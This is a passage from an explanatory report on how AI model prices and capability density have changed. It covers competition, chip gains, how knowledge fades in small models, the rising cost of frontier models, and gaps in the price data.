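Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but he could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The November version of his paper withdraws a result on this question that appeared in the first version. The paper doesn't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because Zhu's task prices covered only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

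### Separating the causes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. Anyone may run an open model, so companies that sell access to one can't charge much more than their costs. The difference between the price trends for closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of the effect of competition. If closed models became nine times cheaper in a year and open ones 4.5 times cheaper, competition would account for a factor of two. If chips also became 1.5 times cheaper for the same computation, a factor of three would remain for everything else.

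In their data the remainder was a factor of about three. This figure is uncertain, and Tadepalli gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for science questions. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold overall, dividing by three and by the 49% annual improvement in chips that Epoch AI estimates (a factor of 1.49) leaves a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 for competition.

The threefold gain is the closest thing to a measure of how fast models get "smaller", but it combines the effects of distillation, overtraining, mixtures of experts, better training data and more efficient serving software. In a forum post on their early results, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separated the number of active parameters a model needs for a given score from the cost of running each parameter. Among the better models, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little, which suggests that much of their saving came from using fewer active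 parameters. The prices compared were all from mid-2025, so old and new models were running on roughly the same generation of chips.

Developers get some of these savings by spending more on training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that they can cut the computation per answer tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much.

Benchmarks can also make a cheap model look more useful than it is, if its training data contained the test questions or its developer optimized it for the test. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if test questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it shrank the estimated price gaps between weaker and stronger models, which lowered the estimated yearly fall in price to about 30%.

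### How much a small model can do

*Condensing Law of Security Information*, a paper from November 2026, summarises the most optimistic claim about small models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed a measure called capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ actual parameters

A model with 2 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it performs like a reference model with 6 billion. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the Tsinghua group fitted a trend to the densities of 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density grows about 12-fold a year, so a model with under 6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

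This doubling can't continue for long, because five years of it would fit the abilities of a 70-billion-parameter model into about 240,000 parameters, slightly fewer than Frankle and Carbin's network for recognizing handwritten digits had before pruning. The Tsinghua group expects the trend to last for a considerable time, but acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability and that the group's density figures depend on common benchmarks.

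Li tested whether the trend also holds for knowledge. If the density law applied, scores on his obscure questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month.

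Small models have therefore caught up with older large ones in reasoning but not in stored facts. Li chose questions that cannot be answered by reasoning, so they are an extreme case, and most tasks need both reasoning and stored facts.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on benchmarks. But a model with 32 billion parameters has a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by Li's estimate it would score about 27 points lower on obscure facts. At 4 bits, it takes up about 16 GB of a 24 GB card. In Qwen3's design, the cache for a text of 32,000 tokens would take up the remaining 8 GB, so an agent that needs 128,000 tokens would not fit. The lag for long agent work is probably longer than a year, at least on a single card.

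### The rising cost of the frontier

Reaching a fixed score became cheaper, but the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Frontier models had become larger and wrote more reasoning. On science questions, scores would have improved only about half as fast if the cost per test had stayed constant. Ord and Epoch AI agree that longer outputs account for much of what models gain from reinforcement learning, but disagree about how long the extra cost will last.

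Suppose the price of a given level of ability falls sevenfold each year, while the price of the most capable models rises fivefold. After a year, a customer who needs the new frontier pays five times the original price, which is 35 times what a customer content with the old frontier pays. Both trends can continue together for as long as customers will pay for the newest abilities.

Wing VC reports that the price of OpenAI's flagship fell from $30 to $1.25 per million tokens, then rose to about $5 with GPT-5.5. The central estimate of GPT-5.5's size is about four times that of GPT-5.4, so price and size may have risen together in this case. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

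Limited capacity can restrict access even after a price cut. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would pay for their use until Anthropic had enough capacity to include the model in subscriptions again.

The claim that AI models "usually get optimised down" is well supported for a fixed benchmark score. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on science questions, the price fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the weakest group of models and 31 a year for the strongest. The claim is less well supported for everything else the original model could do, and it does not hold at the frontier, where each new level has tended to cost more to run than the last.

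The price studies also have a selection problem, because a level of performance enters the data only when a company sells a model that reaches it. If a developer trained a model too expensive to sell and never found a cheaper way to run it, that failure would not appear in any of these trends.
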